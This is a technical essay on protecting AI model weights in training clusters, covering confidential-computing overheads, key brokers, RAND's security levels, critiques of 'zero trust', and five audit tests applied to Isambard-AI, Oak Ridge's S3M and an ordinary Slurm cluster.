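Confidential mode slows training more, even on a single server. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found that it made each training step 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a model of similar size that activates only some of its parameters at a time. With a less precise number format, the slowdown for the 41-billion-parameter model rose to 24%. They attribute the slowdown entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs, since the calculations ran at normal speed. If a 30-day job on 16,384 GPUs took 11% to 13% longer, it would use an extra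 1.3 to 1.5 million GPU-hours.

Traffic between servers is a bigger obstacle. Training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks this, so data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. The encrypted link between CPU and GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second, but a 400-gigabit network port carries 50, so exchanges between servers could take about five times as long. If those exchanges normally took up 10% of each training step and couldn't overlap with computation, the step would become 40% longer.

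That figure is an estimate, because Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between servers. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examines gradient exchange among protected GPUs, which is more frequent and moves more data than the CPU-to-GPU transfers in earlier studies. No results appear to exist yet for a job that spans hundreds of servers.

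Newer hardware may remove the detour by supporting TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), an emerging standard that would let a network card join the protected environment and exchange data directly with the GPU. The tested system didn't yet support it. NVIDIA's rack-scale protection avoids the problem within a rack, but large jobs still send gradients between racks.

Until then, an operator can use part of the design. Nodes can prove their start-up state with an ordinary security chip and receive keys in unprotected memory, which leaves RDMA at full speed. This makes stolen checkpoint files useless and withholds keys from nodes that started with unapproved software. However, an attacker who gains root on an approved node can still read both the keys and the weights from memory.

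### What key control can't do

The broker can refuse further requests and destroy keys, but a program that has already read the decrypted weights can keep using them or send them elsewhere. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a node that an attacker takes over later may already hold the decrypted weights. Repeating attestation during the job can limit further key releases, but only controls on outgoing traffic can keep decrypted weights inside the cluster.

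A broker outage can also block a restart. Running nodes already have their keys and continue training, but a replacement node can't read its part of the checkpoint. As with the policy engine, an hour-long outage has about a 28% chance of coinciding with a failure. On average, an outage of that length would idle the cluster for about nine minutes, a loss of about 2,400 GPU-hours. Backup brokers reduce the risk. Giving spare nodes their keys in advance also reduces it but puts the keys on more machines.

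Losing a key permanently would be far more expensive. The 30-day job uses 11.8 million GPU-hours, worth about $24 million at the earlier assumption of $2 each. If the broker lost the keys to every checkpoint, the next failure could destroy all that work. Each backup of a key reduces this risk, but a thief could steal the backup, and the operator has to destroy it when deleting the checkpoint.

### RAND's security levels

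*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on literature and interviews with more than 30 experts. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the one before and includes the recommendations of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Recommendations that bear on keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights with at least 128-bit encryption |
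| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Use 256-bit encryption in storage and keep every key in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep weights and keys on dedicated machines; have two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Protect weights in use with confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the weights completely; allow no way to recover a lost key |

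A broker with the sample policy meets SL2's recommendations on keys and SL3's two-person rule. It does not meet either level in full, because both also cover staff, buildings and suppliers. SL3, for example, allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights.

SL4 is harder to meet because RAND attaches three conditions to confidential computing. The hardware must resist physical attacks, which most current products treat as out of scope. The key must be generated inside the trusted execution environment and never leave it. The protected program must be audited and signed, and may output only the model's responses.

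The second and third conditions conflict with training on many nodes. If a checkpoint key existed only inside one node, it would be lost when that node failed, and no replacement could read the checkpoint. A broker solves this by holding the key elsewhere, which breaks the condition as written. The operator could come closer to meeting it by running the broker in its own trusted execution environment or an HSM. A training program also has to output checkpoints and gradients, so the operator would need to require that these be encrypted before leaving protected memory.

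For SL5, RAND proposes HSM-like devices that hold the model and can run or fine-tune it without releasing the weights. RAND knew of no existing device that did this, and one open question was how GPUs in separate devices would synchronize weights during training. RAND therefore expected initial training to happen on a completely isolated network, with at most 50 gigabytes of data leaving each month. A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter occupies 500 gigabytes, so stealing it would take ten months even if the thief used the whole allowance.

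RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important but differed widely on what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected it to require help from the national security community.

### Later work on SL5

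In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a draft standard. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Like NIST's supercomputer guidance, the standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, but it adds requirements where NIST's draft relaxes them. It calls for encryption on all links between AI chips, including the fabric traffic that NIST's draft allows to go unencrypted.

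The draft also moves the protected boundary from the server to the AI chip. Each chip would store its keys in a secure component that the host can't access. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the host from its memory before decrypting them. It would encrypt any output before restoring the host's access. A broker could still supply checkpoint keys by encrypting them for a particular chip, so a replacement node could restart the job without exposing a key to its CPU.

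Current hardware doesn't work this way. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code. They also note that even with signed software, an attacker may be able to combine approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. They suggest that chips verify the sequence of operations as well as each program, or that operators run only programs they have checked in combination. Chip designs take years to change, so companies that want these features by 2028 have to negotiate with suppliers now.

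The standard also limits where a job can run. Machines that hold the weights must be in isolated enclaves, each within a single building and with a hardware cap on outgoing data. A company can have enclaves at several sites but can't connect them directly over a network. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues leave this question open because they are unsure whether even several layers of encryption can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

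RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's framework for model weights to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. It proposes five similar levels and identifies 44 ways to steal these insights. A key broker can protect source code and experiment logs much as it protects checkpoints, but an employee could pass on some insights in a brief conversation.

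## How to tell whether a cluster is zero trust

Operators and vendors use "zero trust" for many cluster controls, from login pages to encrypted GPUs. An auditor who hears the term therefore learns little about what an intruder could do inside the cluster.

### The charge that zero trust is a slogan

In *Zero Trust in Zero Trust*, Virgil Gligor (2022), an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that zero trust is a buzzword that has become a slogan. He borrows criteria that the computer scientist David Parnas set out in 1974. By these criteria, a term is a buzzword if people use it to mean different things in different systems, don't explain its consequences, and can't use it to rule out inadequate designs.

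Adoption figures support the charge. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (Aiello, 2024) cites a 2023 survey in which 43% of professionals reported that their companies already had zero-trust solutions. But in December 2022, the Gartner analyst John Watts said that under 1% of large enterprises were actually using zero trust, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The two figures cover different groups, but a gap this wide suggests that people were also counting different things as zero trust.

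Haddock, writing for a security contractor, presents Oak Ridge's service mesh, S3M, as compliant with zero-trust architecture. Skluzacek and colleagues, who built S3M, claim only that it minimizes implicit trust and supports "broader efforts to adopt zero-trust principles". Their wording is more accurate, because S3M stops checking once Slurm accepts a job.

An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, raises a milder objection. An early Forrester definition of zero trust called for secure access to all resources, strict least privilege, and inspection and logging of all traffic, which most IT professionals would already have considered good practice. The article accepts that zero trust has some value of its own, but says many early explanations failed to capture it.

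People apply the term "zero trust" to at least three different controls in clusters. Isambard-AI's designers used it for federated login, Newburn's slides for DPUs, and NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for confidential computing. The table compares typical versions of these controls with the seven tenets of SP 800-207.

| NIST tenet | Federated login | Isolation by DPU | Confidential computing |
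|---|---|---|---|
| Protect every data source and service | Partly: login nodes and portals | Partly: whatever the server can reach through the DPU | Partly: the protected program, its data and its keys |
| Protect all communication equally | Partly: traffic from outside | Partly: filters internal traffic but may not encrypt it | Partly: traffic inside the protected hardware |
| Grant access per session, with least privilege | Yes, for logins | Partly: per customer or job | Yes, for keys |
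| Use a dynamic policy | Partly: the user's role, but often not the laptop's condition | Partly: depends on the system that supplies the rules | Partly: the state of the software when it requests a key |
| Monitor all equipment | No | Partly: observes traffic | Partly: measures software at start-up |
| Keep authenticating and authorizing | Partly: at each new login | No: keeps filtering without rechecking identity | Partly: usually once, at start-up |
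| Gather information to improve policy | Partly: login records | Partly: traffic records | Partly: attestation results |

The three controls complement one another, but even together they don't check whether the owner of a running job still works for the company.

### Whether a training cluster can be zero trust at all

Some people doubt that the term can ever apply to a training cluster. Their argument has four steps:

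1. Zero trust forbids granting access because of network location.
2. The nodes in a training job accept one another's data because they are on the same private fabric.
3. Checking every exchange between them would slow training too much.
4. A training cluster therefore can't be zero trust.

Each part of the argument has named supporters, though none of them makes the whole argument in exactly this form. The rule about location comes from NIST. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, from researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, matches the description of the fabric. It explains that supercomputers traditionally give users unrestricted use of an internal network that can't authenticate the machine at the other end. Macaulay and Bhasker support the claim about cost. In Haddock's summary of their interviews, continuous assessment of programs would have "huge impacts" on speed, memory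 and ease of use. Encrypting traffic between all processes would also require expensive staff and licenses to manage the keys.

Yang Guo, lead author of NIST's overlay for supercomputers, is more optimistic. In a talk reported in GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit*, Guo argued that efficient encryption and division into zones can improve security without reducing performance. That is hard to reconcile with the draft overlay's concession on unencrypted internal traffic. Guo's claim is easier to defend for logins and storage than for gradient traffic.

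Indiviglio and colleagues take a position in between. They call zero trust a "fundamental paradigm shift" away from the castle-and-moat security of supercomputers, but they treat its cost as a problem for engineers to solve rather than a reason to abandon it.

The argument holds for a cluster with one flat network, but not for every cluster. If a scheduler verifies a job's owner and the switches then admit only that job's nodes to a private network, a node's presence on that network is evidence of an earlier access decision. Nodes can also check one another once per connection instead of at every exchange. A node can still send false gradients, just as an employee with valid access to a payroll database can enter false figures, but NIST's tenets cover who may send data, not whether the data is correct.

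Defenders of the term can reply more simply that SP 800-207 allows an implicit trust zone behind each enforcement point. In the enclave variant, that zone can be a whole data center. Haddock suggests that a segment in a supercomputer could be the set of compute nodes one tenant uses.

One objection is that any cluster would then qualify. An operator could draw the zone around all 2,048 nodes, put a firewall in front, and call the old perimeter model zero trust. Gligor comes closest to this objection, arguing that NIST confuses smaller trust zones with less trust and lets zones expand "without recourse", for example when a company connects an outside cloud.

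The rejoinder is correct that having an implicit trust zone doesn't show whether a cluster is zero trust. But NIST also tells organizations to make the zone as small as they can, and its size can be measured by counting the other nodes a compromised node can reach. A cluster where that number is 255 is closer to the ideal than one where it is 2,047.

#### Gligor's general argument

Gligor also has a broader argument, that zero trust is impossible in any access control system. It defines trust as an unjustified belief that some component is secure. An organization with zero trust would therefore have to prove every security property of its network with absolute certainty, as SoS-VO's *Zero Trust in Zero Trust* summarizes the requirement. Devices with firmware that the organization can't inspect make this impossible:

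1. A system wants to admit a device only if the device contains no malware.
2. The system can't open the device, so it sends a random challenge and checks both the answer and the time it takes.
3. An infected device may pass by luck. More challenges reduce that chance but never eliminate it.
4. Monitoring the device's traffic doesn't close the gap, because malware can communicate rarely and hide its messages in ordinary data.

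A training node contains many such devices, including its GPUs, network cards and management controller. But for most purposes, a check with a very small chance of error is good enough. If an infected device had a one-in-a-million chance of passing each independent challenge, it would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing two in a row. Gligor has shown that certainty is impossible in both offices and clusters, and NIST's tenets don't require it. His argument is still a good reason to doubt any vendor who promises to eliminate trust.

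Gligor doesn't reject the whole movement, and credits it with better user authentication and smaller network segments.

### CISA's maturity model

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates zero trust on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no definition. Version 2.0 of its Zero Trust Maturity Model, from April 2023, has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. An organization rates itself in each pillar as traditional, initial, advanced or optimal. In the identity pillar, for example, an organization moves from passwords to multi-factor authentication (MFA), then to phishing-resistant MFA, and finally to continuous checks on users. Visibility, automation and governance apply across all five pillars.

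CISA wrote the model for whole federal agencies, not individual machines. Macaulay (National Centre for Critical Infrastructure Protection, Security and Resilience) and Bhasker (Microsoft) gave a talk in October 2024 on whether it suits supercomputers, listed in UBC's *Digital Research Alliance of Canada* (2024). Their doubts were mostly about the higher stages. For example, they expected the optimal stage of the identity pillar to be too expensive and complex, and to make the machine less useful.

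| Pillar | What the optimal stage involves | Where it fits a training cluster | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Continuous checks on users, with MFA that resists phishing | Logins by engineers and administrators | Jobs that run overnight with nobody present |
| Devices | Continuous checks on equipment, with automated responses | Inventories and firmware checks | Automatic isolation of a node, which can stop a whole job |
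| Networks | Small segments and well-managed encryption | A separate network for each job | Separate keys for over a million pairs of GPUs |
| Applications and workloads | Continuous authorization based partly on behavior | Job submission and APIs | RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system |
| Data | Access only when needed, and encryption even during use | Checkpoints and their keys | Weights in GPU memory, where encryption slows training |

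CISA's ranking of the stages can mislead a cluster operator because it treats more automation as more mature. Unless its error rate is very low, a system that automatically isolates suspicious nodes could do more harm than one that alerts a person.

A rating for the whole organization can also hide the weakest part. A center may have excellent login security but a compute network where every node trusts every other. Macaulay and Bhasker dealt with this by assessing the pillars separately for each of NIST's four zones, and other operators could do the same. Even then, the model doesn't measure how many nodes share one trust zone, so an intruder could reach far more nodes in one cluster than in another with the same rating.

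### Evidence that zero trust reduces breaches

Gligor presents much-cited figures from a survey that the Ponemon Institute carried out for IBM, covering 537 breaches in 17 countries and regions between May 2020 and March 2021. Organizations that hadn't started deploying zero trust lost an average of $5.04 million per breach. The average was $4.38 million for those at an early stage, $3.71 million for those in the middle stage and $3.28 million for those with mature deployments, which is 35% less than for those that hadn't started.

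The pattern is consistent, but it doesn't establish that zero trust caused the savings. Organizations with mature deployments may also have had larger security budgets and better staff. The survey linked automated security tools to savings of $3.81 million and encryption to $1.25 million. Adding the $1.76 million for zero trust gives $6.82 million, more than the average cost of a breach at organizations without zero trust. The savings must overlap, so some of those attributed to zero trust may come from other measures.

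The survey also can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches, because every organization in it had suffered one. Chase Cunningham, a consultant known as Dr. Zero Trust, claims in Hitachi Vantara's *doctor zero trust* that organizations engaged in zero trust don't appear on lists of hacked companies, but the IBM sample includes breached organizations with mature deployments.

Aiello tried to connect specific controls with attacks by asking organizations 30 survey questions about their controls and past incidents, then used statistical tests to develop a four-level maturity scale. Such a survey can find associations, but it can't easily separate cause from effect. For example, an organization with better monitoring may report more incidents because it notices more of them.

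Other surveys measure how zero-trust projects go rather than how many attacks succeed. Network World (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 35% of respondents who had at least partly attempted zero trust suffered failures that harmed their organization. It also cites Accenture's finding that 88% of organizations had faced significant challenges. Gartner linked failures to the lack of a strategic, measurable plan, so the figures may reflect poor management more than a flaw in zero trust.

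Zero-trust products can also have security flaws. Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled* reports that the security company AmberWolf spent seven months examining products from Check Point, Netskope and Zscaler, and found ways to impersonate users, bypass authentication and reach a server that held customers' logs and authentication material. Forrester, where Kindervag coined the term "zero trust", rejected the conclusion that the approach was a "total bust", because other software routinely has similar flaws. That is fair, but a flaw in a gateway is more serious than the same flaw in an ordinary program, because the gateway protects everything behind it.

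None of this evidence comes from training clusters. Red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission, could supply some. *HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025) summarizes a meeting of organizations that work on the security of government supercomputers. The topics included red-team assessments at the Energy Department and sharing their lessons between sites. A red team could attack the same cluster before and after a change and compare how much it was able to reach each time. This would test whether the change limits an attacker's reach, as zero trust is meant to do, but it wouldn't show how often real attackers get in.

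### Five tests with observable results

An operator can run the following tests with a trial account, a spare node and a small red team. Each test produces a list, a number or a time that an outsider can compare across clusters. The operator should repeat them after major upgrades, because a new file server or scheduler can change the results.

#### Does any service admit a machine by its address alone?

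From a node on the internal network, a tester tries to use every service without presenting a credential. The test should cover file servers, the store that PyTorch processes use to find one another, Ray, the fabric manager and the controllers on other nodes. The tester records which services return data or accept a command. No service should do either, except to return information that the operator intends to be public, such as S3M's page of available machines.

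A service can still use location as an extra condition. Users away from campus must connect to the university's VPN and present a short-lived certificate to log in to BlueCrystal 5, another machine in Bristol, according to *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which also runs Isambard-AI. This arrangement passes because the VPN connection alone doesn't let anyone in.

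#### What can one captured node reach?

The operator gives the red team root on one node while a job is running there. The team counts the other nodes it can connect to, the nodes where it can run commands, the users it can impersonate and the projects whose files it can read. It then repeats the count using any keys and passwords it has found.

The repeat count matters because trust zones can depend on one another. Gligor warns that if nobody defines these dependencies, the number of possible attacks between zones can grow with the square of the number of zones. A cluster with 2,048 separately guarded nodes has 2,048 × 2,047 ≈ 4.2 million possible routes from one node to another. Even if a firewall on every node blocks all of these routes, an attacker with a shared scheduler key may still be able to submit jobs to any node.

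This test has no natural pass mark because the nodes in a job have to communicate. But if the count is close to the size of the cluster while several separate jobs are running, the operator has a perimeter model.

#### How long does revoked access last?

The tester opens a login session, creates an API token, starts one job and queues another. The operator then disables the account, and the tester records how long each kind of access keeps working. The longest time matters most, because an attacker will use whatever access remains.

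The operator should run the same test on an administrator's account. According to an older HPE guide, *Change the Keycloak Token Lifetime*, the default token lifetime in the management software for Cray supercomputers is 365 days. A center could require users to log in every morning and still issue administrators tokens that last a year.

#### Can a workload alter its own enforcement point?

The tester tries to change a node's firewall rules, join another job's network and stop the node from sending logs, first as an ordinary user and then as root. Another machine has to verify the results, because someone with root access could make the node report that its rules are still in force.

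Root can always cut off its own node's traffic, but the cluster passes if root can't gain any access that the job didn't already have. Kernel firewalls usually fail this test, while properly configured DPUs and switches can pass.

#### Who can obtain the weights' keys?

The operator lists every person, program and machine that could obtain a key or an unencrypted copy of the weights, including backup administrators and the cloud provider's staff. The tester then sends the key broker three requests for a key, one from a node outside the job, one from an approved node running altered software, and one as an administrator acting alone. The broker should refuse all three.

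The main result is the number of people who could get the weights without anyone else's help. On a well-run cluster, that number would be zero. If the files aren't encrypted, the count includes everyone who can read them or change their permissions.

### Applying the tests to three systems

The table applies the tests to Isambard-AI, the machines behind Oak Ridge's S3M and an ordinary Slurm cluster. The ordinary cluster has a shared MUNGE key, a file server that accepts the user IDs nodes report, unencrypted files and no network separation between jobs. "Not public" means that the operator's published descriptions don't give enough information to tell whether the cluster passes the test.

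| Test | Ordinary Slurm cluster | Isambard-AI | Oak Ridge with S3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any service admit by address alone? | Yes: the file server and the training libraries | Not at login; inside the machine, not public | Not at the gateway; inside the machines, not public |
| What can one captured node reach? | In effect the whole cluster | Not public | Not public; a stolen token works for one project |
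| How long does revoked access last? | Running jobs continue to their time limit, if there is one; a stolen scheduler key works until someone replaces it | Certificates last 12 hours and jobs up to 24; the fate of a removed user's jobs is not public | Users can revoke a token at once; the fate of its running jobs is not public |
| Can a workload alter its own enforcement point? | Yes, with root | Users don't get root; what an attacker with root could change is not public | Jobs run outside the mesh; controls on the nodes are not public |
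| Who can obtain the weights' keys? | There are no keys; anyone who can read the files has the weights | Not public; staff can change file permissions | Not public |

An ordinary cluster fails every test, even if its users log in with security keys. Several fixes take little work, such as limiting which directories each node can mount and setting a maximum length for jobs.

#### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI's best public result is on revocation. Researchers must get a new SSH certificate every 12 hours. An expired certificate blocks new logins, but a connection that is already open could outlast it. BriCS therefore prohibits sessions that continue on a login node after the user disconnects, and staff may end them without warning. BriCS also prohibits AI agents from trying to get around the time limit.

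Jobs can run for at most 24 hours on any of the 1,320 nodes of the second phase. BriCS's *Job scheduling* gives several reasons, including fairness to other users and the chance to install security patches without killing long jobs. A 30-day training run therefore needs at least 30 separate jobs, and the scheduler could check the owner's account at the start of each one. If every restart takes ten minutes and the program saves a checkpoint just before the limit, restarts take up about 0.7% of the run's time.

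Under these limits, some access could last more than a day. If the center relied on expiry alone, someone with a new certificate could submit a job almost 12 hours later, and the job could run for another 24, for a total of almost 36 hours. Queued jobs could extend that further, because a user may have up to 512 jobs running or waiting. The center's kill switches would stop new logins sooner, but they wouldn't stop the person's jobs.

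When a project expires, its members can't submit new jobs but have 30 days to copy their files, according to BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This grace period is sensible for a research service, but an operator with more sensitive models would want to be able to cancel it for one person or project.

The evidence on what an attacker could reach from a captured node is incomplete. The two phases of Isambard-AI have separate storage, and users can't see one phase's files from the other. However, a job can use just one of a node's four GPUs. If the scheduler places different users' jobs on the same node, an attacker with root there could read the memory of up to four jobs. BriCS hides users' jobs from one another and doesn't let anyone run commands as root. These measures protect against ordinary users but not against a flaw that gives an attacker root.

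The center's answers to routine questions also provide some evidence about who can access the weights. If someone leaves a project and their files are locked, the project's head can ask BriCS staff to change the files' permissions or ownership. Staff can therefore technically open a researcher's files, although a privacy policy forbids them to move or copy users' data. Researchers could keep staff from reading checkpoints by encrypting them with keys that the center doesn't hold. They also need to avoid the public project folders, because every user of the platform can see their contents.

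#### Oak Ridge's service mesh

S3M does well at the gateway. Skluzacek and colleagues run it on Oak Ridge's Slate clusters, which host containers, rather than on the nodes that execute the jobs, so a training job with root access on its own node would have no direct way to change the gateway's rules.

OLCF's *Token Management* advises users to request only the permissions they need, to limit the damage from a stolen token. The damage therefore depends partly on whether each researcher follows this advice, so a tester should examine the tokens people actually use as well as the narrowest ones they could create.

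Part of S3M's security still comes from the laboratory's perimeter. Rosendo and colleagues explain that its token-protected messaging service inherits the security posture of the facility whose boundary it crosses, which they give as a reason for the laboratory to run the service. Testing S3M alone is therefore not enough, because an attacker already inside the boundary may not have to pass through S3M.

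"Zero-trust access" fairly describes what Bristol and Oak Ridge have published. Calling either machine a zero-trust cluster would require evidence about its compute nodes, and federal centers are still developing much of the technology involved. Lee described zero trust in government supercomputing as moving "from theory to pilots" in 2025, and the operators at that meeting were asking vendors for fabrics that several tenants could share securely. To support a stronger claim without helping attackers, a center could have an independent red team start from one node, then publish only the number of other nodes the team reached.
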